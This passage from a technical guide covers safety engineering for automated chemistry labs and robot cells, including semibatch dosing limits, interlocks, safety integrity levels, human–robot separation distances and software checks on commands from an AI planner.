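To turn that fraction into a dosing time, suppose that at 60 °C the reaction consumes the unreacted reagent at a rate of 10% a minute. If the pump adds the dose evenly over t minutes, the unreacted fraction is largest at the end, when it equals (10 ÷ t) × (1 − e^(−t/10)). This is always less than 10 ÷ t, so a dosing time of 33 minutes or more is enough.

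| Dosing time | Largest unreacted fraction | Peak if cooling then fails |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 82% | 106 °C |
| 16 minutes | 50% | 88 °C |
| 33 minutes | 29% | 76 °C |
| 40 minutes | 25% | 74 °C |

The cooling must also keep up during normal operation. The dose releases 9 kilojoules in a vessel holding 90 millilitres, and the circuit removes up to 20 watts, so the cooling could handle a dose added over seven and a half minutes. In the glass vessel, the amount of unreacted reagent therefore limits how fast the dose can be added. The production tank has 21.5 times less wall area per litre. If the wall transfers heat equally well, the dose must take at least 21.5 times as long, or about two hours and 40 minutes, and cooling becomes the limit. The European Medicines Agency's guideline expects a company to justify applying a small-scale design space to production.

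Running the reactor colder can make it less safe, because reactions slow down by a factor of two or three for every 10 °C, according to ESCIS, and a slow reaction lets reagent build up. *Insights into maximum temperature of synthesis reactions in isothermal homogeneous semibatch reactors* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that for slow or very exothermic reactions, the peak temperature follows an S-shaped curve as the operating temperature changes. The reactor cell shows the same effect if its reaction slows by a factor of three per 10 °C. A 33-minute dose at 60 °C passes, and a 40-minute dose at 55 °C just passes, but a 33-minute dose at 55 °C would peak at 80 °C, which is too hot. Separate ranges for dosing time and temperature would allow that combination, because each setting is acceptable in one of the other two. The domain therefore needs the peak-temperature formula itself as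 a constraint.

A system can also calculate the peak temperature continuously. *Reaction optimisation in safe conditions using the normalised thermal potential* (Dupasquier, Guinand and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a one-litre reactor, using an electric heater to imitate the reaction's heat. The system switched the feed on and off so that the predicted peak never exceeded 60 °C. The simulated reaction was 95% complete after about 4.8 hours, compared with 8.7 hours for a constant feed at 40 °C, so a good constraint can make a process faster as well as safer. Because the reaction was simulated, the test showed only that the control method works when the model of the reaction is right.

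With real chemicals, the problem is often an inadequate model of the reaction. Nomen and Sempere cite two studies that attributed 34% and 31% of runaway reactions to people not knowing the chemistry in the reactor.

### Noticing that conditions have changed

The simplest check compares each sensor reading with its limit. A missing reading should count as a failed condition, because a broken stirrer sensor provides no evidence that the stirrer is turning.

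The system should also compare measurements with its predictions, because something can be wrong even when every reading is within limits. Twenty minutes into a 33-minute dose, the reaction should have released about 3.1 kilojoules. The cell can estimate the actual heat released from the coolant's flow rate and temperature rise, although this needs careful calibration in such a small vessel. If the reaction has released only 1.5 kilojoules, about 44% of the dose remains unreacted in the vessel, well above the 31% limit, while the thermometer still reads a steady 60 °C. The cause might be an impurity that slows the reaction. The software can detect the missing heat but cannot identify the impurity. This comparison would not detect an impurity that only lowers the decomposition temperature.

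*Safe-SDL* recommends restricting operations when predictions and measurements keep diverging, until someone determines whether the model or a sensor is at fault. Some divergence is normal. Canty, Bennett and colleagues note in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* that digital twins slowly become less accurate representations of their equipment.

Software also needs to recognise inputs unlike those its developers tested it on. One method measures how far a proposed recipe is from the nearest tested one. Another trains several models on the same data and treats strong disagreement between them as a sign that the recipe is unfamiliar. But models trained on the same data may share a mistake, and a wrongly labelled bottle makes an unfamiliar mixture look familiar to either method. A strict threshold will also reject many harmless recipes, which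 tempts people to switch the check off.

### Choosing what to do

When the system detects a departure, the right response depends mainly on how much time is left. If the planner proposes an unfamiliar recipe before dosing starts, the cell can pause and leave the starting material in its rack until a chemist arrives in the morning.

Pausing is less safe once a vessel contains something reactive. ESCIS describes a plant where a technical problem interrupted the transfer of a molten chemical to smaller containers, so the staff left 2,600 kilograms of it in a heated reactor over a weekend without stirring. They expected to lose 1% of the product a day, based on a laboratory test in which heat could escape. The large, still mass trapped the heat, and the reactor burst on Sunday evening. An operating domain should therefore include a maximum holding time.

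If the reaction is releasing too little heat, the cell should stop the feed but keep stirring and hold the vessel at 60 °C, so that the remaining reagent reacts gradually. Chilling the vessel would slow the reaction and leave the reagent to react later. If the temperature is already climbing, the cell should apply full cooling.

If the cooling has failed, the dosing time determines how the cell can respond. After a 16-minute dose, with half the reagent unreacted, the liquid would boil in about seven minutes, assuming the reaction rate doubles for every 10 °C rise. A chemist 30 minutes away would arrive too late, so the cell would have to quench (stop) the reaction with cold solvent or a chemical inhibitor. A 100-millilitre vessel that already holds 90 millilitres has little room for either, so the cell would have to drain the contents into a larger container of cold liquid. After a 33-minute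 dose, the temperature would peak at 76 °C, below boiling, so the cell can stop the feed, keep stirring and phone the chemist.

In some processes no human response is fast enough. *Safe-SDL* mentions a heating technique that exceeds 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. Such processes need a safe response that is built into the equipment and tested in advance. Liu and colleagues' system had an emergency stop, but they never used it in the physical experiments, so their results don't show whether it works.

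### Does discovery mean leaving the domain?

The main objection to operating domains is that research is meant to explore the unknown, so a domain built from known reactions might exclude exactly the experiments worth doing. Caution does have drawbacks. Canty, Bennett and colleagues observe that current self-driving laboratories are either technically limited or deployed cautiously to reduce risk, and that few are relevant enough to industry to attract much funding.

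But a domain limits hazards such as heat, pressure and toxicity, and a system can make a discovery without increasing any of them. Liu and colleagues' agent searched for the best way to make a dye, using 0.2-millilitre samples that contained about 0.01 moles of starting material per litre. A reaction that released 100 kilojoules per mole would warm such a sample by about half a degree, even if it happened instantly. The agent could therefore try different oxidants with little thermal risk.

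Tight limits can even help a search. When Liu and colleagues replayed the data with different injection limits, the agent typically measured the best of the 28 samples at about its seventh injection. In the only run where it was allowed all 28, it worked through them in order and reached the best one at its 21st. The best sample was always within the permitted set, and the agent could not have found it otherwise.

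For those cases, the domain can widen in stages as measurements come in. Suppose the heat released by a new reaction is unknown, and the cell has the same 17-degree margin between 60 and 77 °C. Each litre can safely release about 31 kilojoules at once. The team can start at 0.055 moles per litre if it assumes that the reaction releases 560 kilojoules a mole, the figure ESCIS lists for one very energetic kind of hydrogenation. If a calorimeter then shows that the reaction releases only 100 kilojoules a mole, the limit rises to 0.31 moles per litre. Once the team has also measured the reaction's speed, it can use controlled dosing and go up to 1 mole per litre. The permitted concentration has then grown 18-fold, and at no stage would a cooling failure have taken the vessel above 77 °C. Tests on a few milligrams have to come first, because these limits assume that the new mixture doesn't boil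 or decompose at a lower temperature than the old one.

Smaller quantities release less total energy and lose heat faster, but they don't reduce the adiabatic temperature rise, which depends on concentration. Going from 90 millilitres to 0.2 at the same concentration cuts the energy from 9 kilojoules to 20 joules. Even at that scale, a toxic gas can be harmful, and certain compounds detonate from friction alone.

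New chemistry of that kind needs separate approval from a person. The planner may propose such an experiment but should not be able to approve it. HSE's guidance describes reviewing molecules for reactive groups such as peroxides, nitro compounds and acetylenes. Software could run this review and send any match to a chemist before the cell makes any of the compound.

Canty, Bennett and colleagues write that an experiment-planning system can take its constraints from prior knowledge or learn them during experiments. Letting the system learn which settings give a poor yield is harmless, but to learn the temperature at which a mixture decomposes, it would have to reach that temperature, which is dangerous. The team should measure that limit in a calorimeter designed for runaway reactions.

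A human operator tends to stay near familiar settings, but automated search that scores faster recipes higher will keep choosing the shortest dose the domain allows. A slightly wrong limit may then affect hundreds of runs instead of a few, so the margins should be wider than for a process with fixed settings.

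## Physical safeguards

Physical safeguards enforce some of the limits set by a cell's operating domain, and reduce the harm if something still goes wrong, regardless of what the planning software orders. Engineers remove the hazard if they can, then contain what remains, then guard against it with automatic devices, and only then rely on people to follow a procedure. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from two international standards bodies, gives a shorter version of this order, taken from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. It puts safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users.

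Procedures come last because people forget them or skip them when they are in a hurry. Lockout is well known, yet in the three investigated deaths that Layne cites, none of the workers had carried it out properly.

### Removing and containing the hazard

The surest way to prevent a four-minute dose is to fit a pump too slow to deliver one. A pump with a top speed of 0.6 millilitres a minute takes at least 33 minutes to deliver 20 millilitres, whatever rate the planner sets, and 33 minutes is the shortest safe dosing time for the recipe. This protection depends on keeping the same tubing, because with tubing 25% wider the pump could finish in about 21 minutes.

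Keeping less material in the cell also limits how much a fault can release. If the pump draws from a half-litre bottle, a valve that sticks open could release 25 doses. If it draws from a 20-millilitre reservoir that the robot refills for each vessel, the valve can release only one. However, refilling adds a transfer that could spill, and a planner error could still trigger a second refill.

An enclosure contains splashes and broken glass and keeps hands away from hot parts. It also needs ventilation so that flammable vapour doesn't build up. Suppose spilled solvent evaporates at half a gram a second while a fan draws out 0.1 cubic metres of air a second. The outgoing air then contains 5 grams of vapour per cubic metre. Toluene, a common solvent, can ignite at roughly 40. The vapour is more concentrated close to the spill, so anything that could spark should be kept away from places where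 solvent could spill. If the fan stops, the average concentration in a one-cubic-metre enclosure rises from 5 to 40 grams per cubic metre in 70 seconds.

Pressure relief protects a vessel from bursting. A relief valve opens when the pressure overcomes a spring, and a bursting disc tears at a set pressure. Neither needs electricity or software. The opening must be large enough to release vapour as fast as the reaction produces it. The production tank has 10,000 times the volume of the glass vessel, so with the same recipe and pressure it can produce vapour 10,000 times as fast and needs 10,000 times the vent area. A 3-millimetre vent on the glass vessel therefore becomes a 30-centimetre vent on the tank, 100 times as wide, although the tank itself is only 21.5 times as wide as the vessel. A mixture that foams may need a larger vent. The vent should lead to a catch tank, because the escaping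 mixture is hot and may be toxic.

### Interlocks and emergency stops

An interlock blocks an action until a condition holds. In the reactor cell, one interlock keeps the heater off unless air is flowing through the enclosure, and another keeps the arm still while the door is open. Closing the door should not restart the arm. Someone outside the fence should have to press a reset button after checking that nobody is inside, because several workers in Layne's study died when a robot restarted by itself.

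An emergency stop button works only if someone is there to press it, so the one in the reactor cell offers no protection at night, when the cell is empty. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a cell at Siemens in which a humanoid robot picks up and drops small cubes. A light curtain, a row of light beams across the cell's open side, stops the robot when anyone breaks a beam. The researchers treat the emergency stop button as a supplement to the curtain, in line with the standard for such buttons.

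Machinery standards define three types of stop. A Category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A Category 1 stop uses power to bring the machine to rest, then cuts the power. A Category 2 stop brings the machine to rest in the same way but leaves the power on. A fast-moving arm holding a glass vessel should use a Category 1 stop, with a spring-loaded gripper and brakes that hold without electricity.

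The reactor's stop button should turn off the pump and heater but leave the stirrer and cooling running. If it cut all the power, reagent already in the vessel would keep reacting, and without stirring, the heat would reach the cooled wall more slowly. This could cause the accident the button is meant to prevent. The team can put the stirrer and cooling on a separate supply with a battery, and enclose the stirrer so that nobody gets caught in it. If the power still fails, springs should close the feed valve and open the coolant valve.

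*Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) recommends testing how robots stop by withdrawing their permission to act at random points and comparing the results against an approved plan. For the reactor cell, the team could fill the vessels with water and interrupt the dose after 5, 15 and 30 minutes, and again while the arm is holding a vessel. Testing with water will show whether the stirrer stays on, but not how the reaction behaves.

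A stop can also damage equipment. Electronic Design's *The Case for a Safety-First Foundation in Embodied AI* (2025), by the head of a company that sells robot safety software, argues for control barrier functions that make the smallest correction needed instead of halting the robot. Fewer unnecessary stops would help in the reactor cell too. But the corrections depend on accurate sensor readings and an accurate model, so the cell still needs a simple stop for when either is wrong.

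### One safety function, from sensor to valve

A safety function is an automatic action that prevents or limits one specific harm. In the reactor cell, one safety function shuts off the feed if the cooling fails. A sensor in the coolant pipe, separate from the one the ordinary controller uses, measures the flow. A safety controller checks many times a second whether the flow is below a set minimum, and treats a missing reading as zero flow. If the flow is too low, the controller cuts the current to an electromagnet that holds the feed valve open, and a spring closes the valve. The valve stays closed until a person resets it.

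The choice of sensor matters as much as the valve. Suppose the cooling fails 30 minutes into a 33-minute dose. A thermometer cut-off set to 65 °C would take almost three minutes to act, and the pump would add reagent the whole time. The temperature would peak at about 81 °C, above the team's cap of 77 °C. The coolant sensor detects the failure within seconds, which keeps the peak at 76 °C. The cell still needs a temperature cut-off, because a faulty heater can overheat the vessel while the coolant flows normally.

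Neither cut-off would detect a four-minute dose. When the dose ends, 82% of the reagent is still unreacted, but the reaction gives off only about 12 watts and the cooling can remove 20. The flow and temperature both look normal, but a cooling failure at that moment would heat the vessel to 106 °C. Only the slow pump prevents this, which is a good reason to change the design before adding alarms.

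### How reliable is reliable enough?

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4. IEC 61511 applies the same grades to chemical manufacturing and other process industries.

| Grade | Average probability of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
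| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The probabilities apply to functions that a plant needs at most once a year, such as the coolant cut-off, and the hourly rates to those it needs more often, such as a door interlock.

The team works out the grade from the risk. If the production tank's cooling fails once in five years, and the company will accept one overheated tank in 1,000 years, the cut-off may fail at most once in every 200 times it is needed. That probability, 0.005, is in the range for SIL 2.

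To check whether the cut-off is good enough, let λ be the rate of dangerous failures that nobody notices until the next test, such as a valve that has stuck open. Let T be the time between tests. Just after a test the cut-off almost certainly works, and just before the next one the probability that it has failed is about λT. The average over the whole period is therefore about half of that:

average probability of failure = λT ÷ 2

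If the whole chain of sensor, controller and valve has a failure rate λ of 10⁻⁶ an hour, and the team tests it once a year (every 8,760 hours), its average probability of failing on demand is 0.0044, which just meets the target. Monthly tests would cut this to about 0.0004, provided each test closes the valve. A test of the controller alone would not detect a stuck valve.

The published failure rates are inexact and can vary with the standard used to calculate them. Ding and colleagues reproduce Siemens' figures for an emergency stop that qualifies for SIL 3, which are 7.35 dangerous failures per billion hours by one standard's method and 12.4 by another's.

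To earn a grade, a safety function must have a low failure rate and also meet the standards' requirements for how engineers design, check and maintain it. These requirements are needed because a software mistake is present from the first day, and testing the valve every year won't find it. ISO/IEC describes how the field's focus moved from worn-out hardware to design mistakes of this kind as software took over safety functions.

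### Why a second channel helps less than expected

The team can add a second channel, with its own sensor, controller and valve, so that either channel can close the feed. If the channels failed independently, the probability that both had failed would average (λT)² ÷ 3, or about 0.00003. (The divisor is 3 because the average of t² between 0 and T is T² ÷ 3.)

In practice, some events disable both channels. Suppose that 10% of failures have a shared cause, the share Ding and colleagues describe as conservative. The calculation then has two parts:

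- independent failures of both channels: (0.9λT)² ÷ 3 ≈ 0.00002
- failures with a shared cause: 0.1λT ÷ 2 ≈ 0.00044

The total is about 0.00046, which is almost ten times better than one channel but 18 times worse than the calculation for independent channels. More than 95% of the total comes from the shared cause.

| Design | Average probability of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0044 |
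| Two channels, 10% shared causes | 0.00046 |
| Three channels, 10% shared causes | 0.00044 |
| Two channels, 5% shared causes | 0.00024 |

Adding a third channel hardly reduces the total chance of failure. Halving the chance of failures from shared causes nearly halves the total, so the money is better spent on making the two channels different.

Sharing a sensor removes most of the benefit of a second channel. If half of a channel's failures come from its sensor and both channels use the same one, the probability that both fail is about 0.0022, only half that of a single channel, even if everything else is independent. A shared power supply is less of a problem if it goes dead, because the springs close both valves, but a voltage surge could damage both controllers. Two copies of the same program will make the same mistake at the same moment. An intruder who can rewrite the safety controllers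 could also make both channels fail, as could a technician who miscalibrates both sensors.

A better second channel for the reactor cell would be a mechanical thermostat, wired directly to its own valve, that contains no software and takes no readings from the first channel. Different people should test the two channels on different days.

### Keeping people clear of robots

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the new edition with the 2011 edition. The old edition required every robot to meet a reliability level equivalent to safety integrity level (SIL) 2. The new one allows SIL 1 for small robots whose arm weighs at most 10 kilograms, pushes with at most 50 newtons and moves at no more than 250 millimetres a second. It still requires SIL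 2 for all other robots.

KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by a maker of robot controls, points out that the new edition no longer requires a fault-tolerant design if the failure rate is low enough. The common-cause calculation partly supports this, since one good channel can be better than two poor ones that are prone to fail from the same causes. But a second channel also protects against a wrong estimate of the first one's failure rate.

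The new edition also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". Hartmann and colleagues explain that safety depends on the whole application, not just the robot. For example, a light arm that is safe when holding a sponge can be dangerous when holding a needle.

The simplest protection is a guarded cell, with a fence, an interlocked door and a light curtain wherever materials pass through. This suits the reactor cell because people rarely need to go in. Where people and robots share space, the standard allows either gentle contact or a robot that slows down and stops before it reaches a person.

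For gentle contact, engineers limit the force and pressure on each part of the body. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains how a force limit becomes a speed limit. The calculation treats the body part as a spring of stiffness k that must absorb the energy of the impact without the force exceeding F. If m is the combined effective mass of the robot (m_r) and the body part (m_h), where 1/m = 1/m_r + 1/m_h, then

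highest speed = F ÷ √(m × k)

If a hand can withstand 140 newtons and has a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms, and the robot's effective mass is 5 kilograms, their reduced mass is 0.54 kilograms. The robot can then move at up to about 0.7 metres a second without exceeding the force limit. A sharp tool must move much more slowly because it concentrates the same force on a tiny area. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition requires companies to measure forces and pressures in the actual application, so a calculation like this is only a starting point.

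Speed and separation monitoring keeps enough distance for the robot to stop before a person can reach it. The formula in *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* adds up everything that could reduce that distance. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) gives 1.6 metres a second as the walking speed to assume when the person's speed isn't measured and the distance is more than half a metre. If the robot moves at 1 metre a second, the sensors and controller react in 0.1 seconds, and the arm takes another 0.3 seconds to stop, the person could walk 0.64 metres before the robot stops, and the robot would travel 0.1 metres before it starts to brake.

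| What uses up the distance | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The person walks until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| The robot moves before it starts braking | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| The robot moves while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
| The person's hand is ahead of the part the sensor detects | assumed | 0.20 m |
| The position measurements are wrong | assumed | 0.10 m |
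| Total | | 1.19 m |

Walking accounts for more than half of the 1.19 metres. If the robot slows to 0.25 metres a second and can then stop in 0.1 seconds, the distance falls to about 0.66 metres, mostly because the person has less time to walk. Without that slowdown, someone running at 3 metres a second would need 1.75 metres. BSI's *Safety of machinery positioning of safeguards* (2024) notes that the standard for placing light curtains and similar devices does not cover running, jumping or falling, so a site where people might run needs extra space or a fence.

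The required distance also changes as equipment ages. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes a case in which the reaction time grows by 0.06 seconds, the brakes weaken and the position error grows by 10 centimetres. The required distance rises from about 1.90 to 2.86 metres, with the weaker brakes accounting for 0.70 metres of the increase. A robot that keeps 2 metres from people would meet the original requirement but be 86 centimetres too close after this wear, even if its settings stayed the same.

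Many cells enforce these distances with a laser scanner and two zones. In the design described in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), the robot runs at full speed while the outer zone is clear, slows steadily as a person approaches and stops when the person enters the inner zone. The system in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) recalculated the stopping zone ten times a second, so the zone grew when the robot sped up and shrank when the robot slowed. People could walk nearby, and production took only 11% longer than it would have with no safety stops.

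### Mobile and humanoid robots

A laboratory may want a robot to carry samples between rooms. Driverless trucks are covered by an international standard, ISO 3691-4. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports that the final part of a US series on industrial mobile robot safety appeared in September 2026. That part covers the duties of companies that use mobile robots day to day.

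Robots that have to balance are harder to safeguard because they fall over when the power is cut. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap. An ordinary robot is safe without power, so two heavy-duty switches with a well-known failure rate can stop it. A humanoid has to keep balancing after it stops, and nobody has established a failure rate for its balancing software. If it is told to stop while one foot is in the air, it may have to finish the step before stopping.

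When the researchers interrupted the radio link to their humanoid, it came to a balanced stop within 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. This is encouraging, but 12 successes are compatible with a true fall rate of up to about 22% (at the 95% confidence level). The researchers put the worst-case total response time at 1.1 seconds, most of which is the time the robot takes to stop moving. A person at walking speed covers 1.76 metres in that time, more than the 1.5-metre width of the workspace, and the robot might also be walking towards the person.

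BSI explains that existing standards leave a gap because the driverless-truck standard excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, and the service-robot standard does not cover industrial sites. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, should close part of this gap. Novanta, which takes part in the drafting, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so publication is likely in 2028 at the earliest. According to Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations*, China is the only country with a complete national standard for humanoids.

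ISO's committee draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, may be of limited use to chemical laboratories. It excludes corrosive and potentially explosive surroundings and loads such as acids and bases, so it would not cover a humanoid carrying such reagents to a reactor cell. A wheeled cart that stays upright without power is the better choice for now.

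### Can a learned model perform a safety function?

AI models that learn from examples can detect things that ordinary safety sensors miss. Bricher and Müller point out that laser scanners cannot tell a person from another moving object or a hand from a head. They used a camera and several learned models to locate people or parts of their bodies, then set a robot's speed based on how close the person was and how much force each body part can safely take. The robot finished a screwdriving task up to 15% faster than with conventional safety equipment. A learned model might also recognise an unusual scene that nobody installed a sensor for, such as a cracked vessel or a person lying on the floor.

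Such a model's failure rate is hard to estimate. Engineers can estimate a valve's rate from many similar valves that wear out in similar ways. A model instead fails on scenes that its training did not prepare it for, and how often those occur depends on the room, the lighting and what people do there.

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on railways, contrasts the 80 to 99% accuracy typical of AI models with the SIL 3 requirement of fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. The two figures can't be compared directly, because accuracy is usually measured per image and a SIL per hour. If misses were independent, a model that misses a person in 1% of images would miss the same person five times in a row only once in ten billion attempts. But someone crouching behind a rack looks much the same from one image to the next, so the model may miss that person every time,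 which is another example of common-cause failure.

Testing alone would take too long to show that a model meets the SIL 2 limit of fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. To show this with 95% confidence, a company would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure, which is more than 340 years for one cell, or a year for more than 340 cells operating under similar conditions. After retraining the model, the company would have to start again or show that the old evidence still applies.

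ISO/IEC's report adds that a learned model often has no complete specification to test it against, and that a model that keeps learning gradually moves away from the behaviour engineers tested. Some safety standards forbid AI in safety functions outright. The report instead sorts uses of AI by how much safety depends on them, and AI technologies by how well existing standards can deal with them. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes the scale for uses as running from level A1, where AI makes automatic decisions inside a safety system, to level D, where AI is not part of the safety function and cannot interfere with it.

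The hydrogen system is at level D. Its AI predicts where leaking gas will spread and advises the operators, while a conventional emergency shutdown works independently. Both take the same input, so a faulty gas sensor could cause errors in both, but a fault in the AI would not affect the shutdown.

ISO/IEC wrote the report to make developers aware of the risks of using AI in safety functions and of the methods available. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to contain requirements as well as guidance and worked examples. Its scope includes both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that protect people from equipment run by AI, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*. The comment period for the draft worked examples closed in April 2026.

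Until better evidence exists, a learned model should be able to tighten safety restrictions but not loosen them. In the reactor cell, a camera model could stop the arm when it detects a person, but it should not be able to start the arm while the door is open. Bricher and Müller's system, by contrast, lets the robot move faster when the model detects nobody nearby, though they describe it as a feasibility study and not a certified safety system. Even if the model can only stop the arm, a false alarm could leave a finished vessel on the hot reactor station, so the station must be able to cool the vessel without the arm.

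## Software checks on commands

The slow pump and the coolant cut-off protect the reactor cell whatever the planner orders, but they act late and crudely. Closing the feed valve halfway through a dose usually spoils the batch. A command check can reject a bad dose before any reagent leaves its bottle, and the planner can propose a better one seconds later. The check can also enforce rules that no valve or switch covers, such as the order in which two reagents are added to a vessel.

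### One command, from request to confirmation

In *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that every command have five parts: the kind of device, the operation, the settings with their units, the conditions for waiting and retrying, and an identifying key. For example, the planner may want 20 millilitres of reagent added to vessel 7 over 40 minutes. If the confirmation is lost and the command is repeated, the repeated command has the same key, so the software does not run it again and the vessel does not receive a double dose.

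The first check is on format and rejects any command with a missing part or with text where a number belongs. The next check is on units. The planner might give the pumping rate as 30, intended as millilitres an hour. If the pump's software reads that as millilitres a minute, an ordinary pump will deliver a 40-minute dose in 40 seconds.

A range check then compares each setting with its limits. Zhang, Wu and colleagues give a sample description of a heater that accepts settings from 4 to 150 °C. The reactor cell's recipe must stay below 65 °C, so the check needs the limits of the operating domain as well as those of the device. It must also count earlier doses, because three commands for 20 millilitres each would satisfy a 20-millilitre limit but together deliver 60 millilitres.

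Next, the software checks the state of the equipment. Vessel 7 must be in the reactor station, with the stirrer turning and the coolant flowing. Preferably, the software checks these conditions with sensors and doesn't rely only on a record of past commands. Finally, it locks the pump and the station so that no other program can start rinsing the feed line during the dose. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a simpler lock for a laboratory robot run by AI agents. The software will not start a second series of experiments while one is active.

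*Safe-SDL* arranges such checks into a transaction, a database term for a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. Its six-phase protocol, CRUTD, is named after the first five phases.

| Phase | What happens to the dose command |
|---|---|
| Create | The planner submits the request, and the software logs it with the reasoning behind it |
| Read | The software locks the pump and the station and records the current sensor readings |
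| Undergo | A digital twin simulates the dose from start to finish |
| Test | The software compares the simulated run with the limits of the operating domain |
| Do | The pump runs, and stops if the readings depart too far from the simulation |
| Confirm | Sensors verify that the dose arrived, and the software releases the locks |

The simulation has to cover the whole run. A check of the final state alone would miss the danger at the end of a four-minute dose, because an hour or so later the reagent would have reacted and the vessel would be back to normal.

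### Acts that have no undo

*Safe-SDL* prescribes a "rollback" after a failed operation. Database software can undo a failed transaction by restoring the old values, but some physical operations can't be undone. If a pump fails after delivering 12 of 20 millilitres of a reagent, it can't recover what it delivered, because the reagent has mixed with the contents of the vessel and some of it has reacted. An arm can return a vessel to its rack and a heater can cool down, but the contents of the vessel may still have changed.

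Zhang, Wu and colleagues propose that each device's description mark its irreversible operations. The software could then require a higher level of approval for these operations or forbid automatic retries. They also distinguish commands that a device has accepted, meaning queued, from those it has completed. A planner that treats an accepted command as completed might start heating a vessel before its reagent arrives.

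When a 20-millilitre dose is interrupted, the right next step depends on how much reagent has already been delivered. If a balance under the reagent bottle shows that 12 millilitres have left it, 8 remain to be added. Without a balance or flow meter, the software cannot determine whether to add 8 millilitres, 20 or none, so it should keep the stirrer and cooling on and leave the decision to a chemist.

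A crash of the control software raises the same problem on a larger scale, because the saved record may describe an experiment that is no longer running. When the software in *La Agente Óptima* restarts, it compares the record with reality. If it crashed during an experiment, it puts the robot into an error state instead of resuming. It also hands the robot over to a human if the same fault occurs twice in a row. It identifies a repeated fault by the type of error and the device or setting involved, and ignores the wording of the message, which includes times and volumes that differ each time. Restarting the server does not reset the count of repeated faults.

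### RABIT at the Hein Lab

*RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) describes a detailed test of a rule checker for commands at the Hein Lab, a chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia in Canada. The lab's equipment includes a six-jointed robot arm, a powder dispenser, a syringe pump, a centrifuge, a shaker and a hotplate. Researchers there write short Python programs to run experiments, and mistakes in the code can be expensive. The dispenser's glass door has broken because a programmer forgot the line that opens it.

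The team drew its rules from three months of recorded robot commands, checks already in the laboratory's programs, and the laboratory's researchers, whose view prevailed when the sources conflicted. Eleven of the rules are general. Four concern doors. An arm may not enter a device whose door is closed, a door may not close on an arm, and a device with a door may start only when the door is closed and must keep it closed while running. Two more let the arm move only to an unoccupied place and pick something up only with an empty gripper. Another two let a device such as a heater or shaker run only if it holds a container and the container isn't empty. For a transfer of material, both containers must be unstoppered, the source must not be empty, and the destination must have room. The eleventh rule sets a maximum for settings such as temperature and stirring speed.

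The other four rules are specific to the Hein Lab. Liquid may go into a container only after a solid. A container may go into the centrifuge only if it holds both a solid and a liquid, it has a stopper, and the red dot on the centrifuge faces north.

RABIT intercepts each command and looks up its preconditions, which must be true before the action starts. For example, the dispenser's door must be open before the arm moves inside. If a precondition fails, RABIT stops the experiment and alerts the user. Otherwise it predicts the resulting state, lets the command run, and then reads the actual state from the devices. If the two states differ, RABIT treats this as a malfunction and also stops the experiment. Wattoo and colleagues chose to stop the experiment because the laboratory recommended it, but they note that stopping can itself be dangerous, for instance if the arm is left holding a volatile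 substance.

For the main test, the researchers built a mock-up with two inexpensive arms and cardboard or toy versions of the equipment. They first broke rules on purpose, and RABIT detected every violation. A collaborator acting as a naive programmer then made 16 potentially unsafe changes to the programs by deleting commands, reordering them or altering coordinates. RABIT caught 8 of the 16. It caught 12 after the researchers modified it, and 13 (81%) with the addition of a simulator of the arm's movements. The last two figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers made the modifications after seeing which errors RABIT had missed.

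| Possible damage | Errors | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wasted chemicals | 3 | 1 |
| Broken glassware | 1 | 1 |
| Harm to the platform, walls or cheap objects | 6 | 4 |
| Harm to expensive equipment | 6 | 6 |

The last column adds up to 12, so it appears to describe the modified version without the simulator. Catching all six of the most serious errors is a good result, but with only six cases, the true miss rate could be as high as about 39% (at the 95% confidence level). Wattoo and colleagues warn against expecting the same detection rates in a working laboratory.

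In one test that RABIT missed, the two arms collided because each used its own coordinates, and converting both to a shared system left an average error of 3 centimetres. The researchers addressed this by letting only one arm move at a time or by putting a software wall between them. In another, the arm hit the platform with the vial it was holding because RABIT had not allowed for the vial's length. The researchers fixed that too, but they could not make RABIT catch experiments that carried on without a vial, because the gripper had no sensor to detect one.

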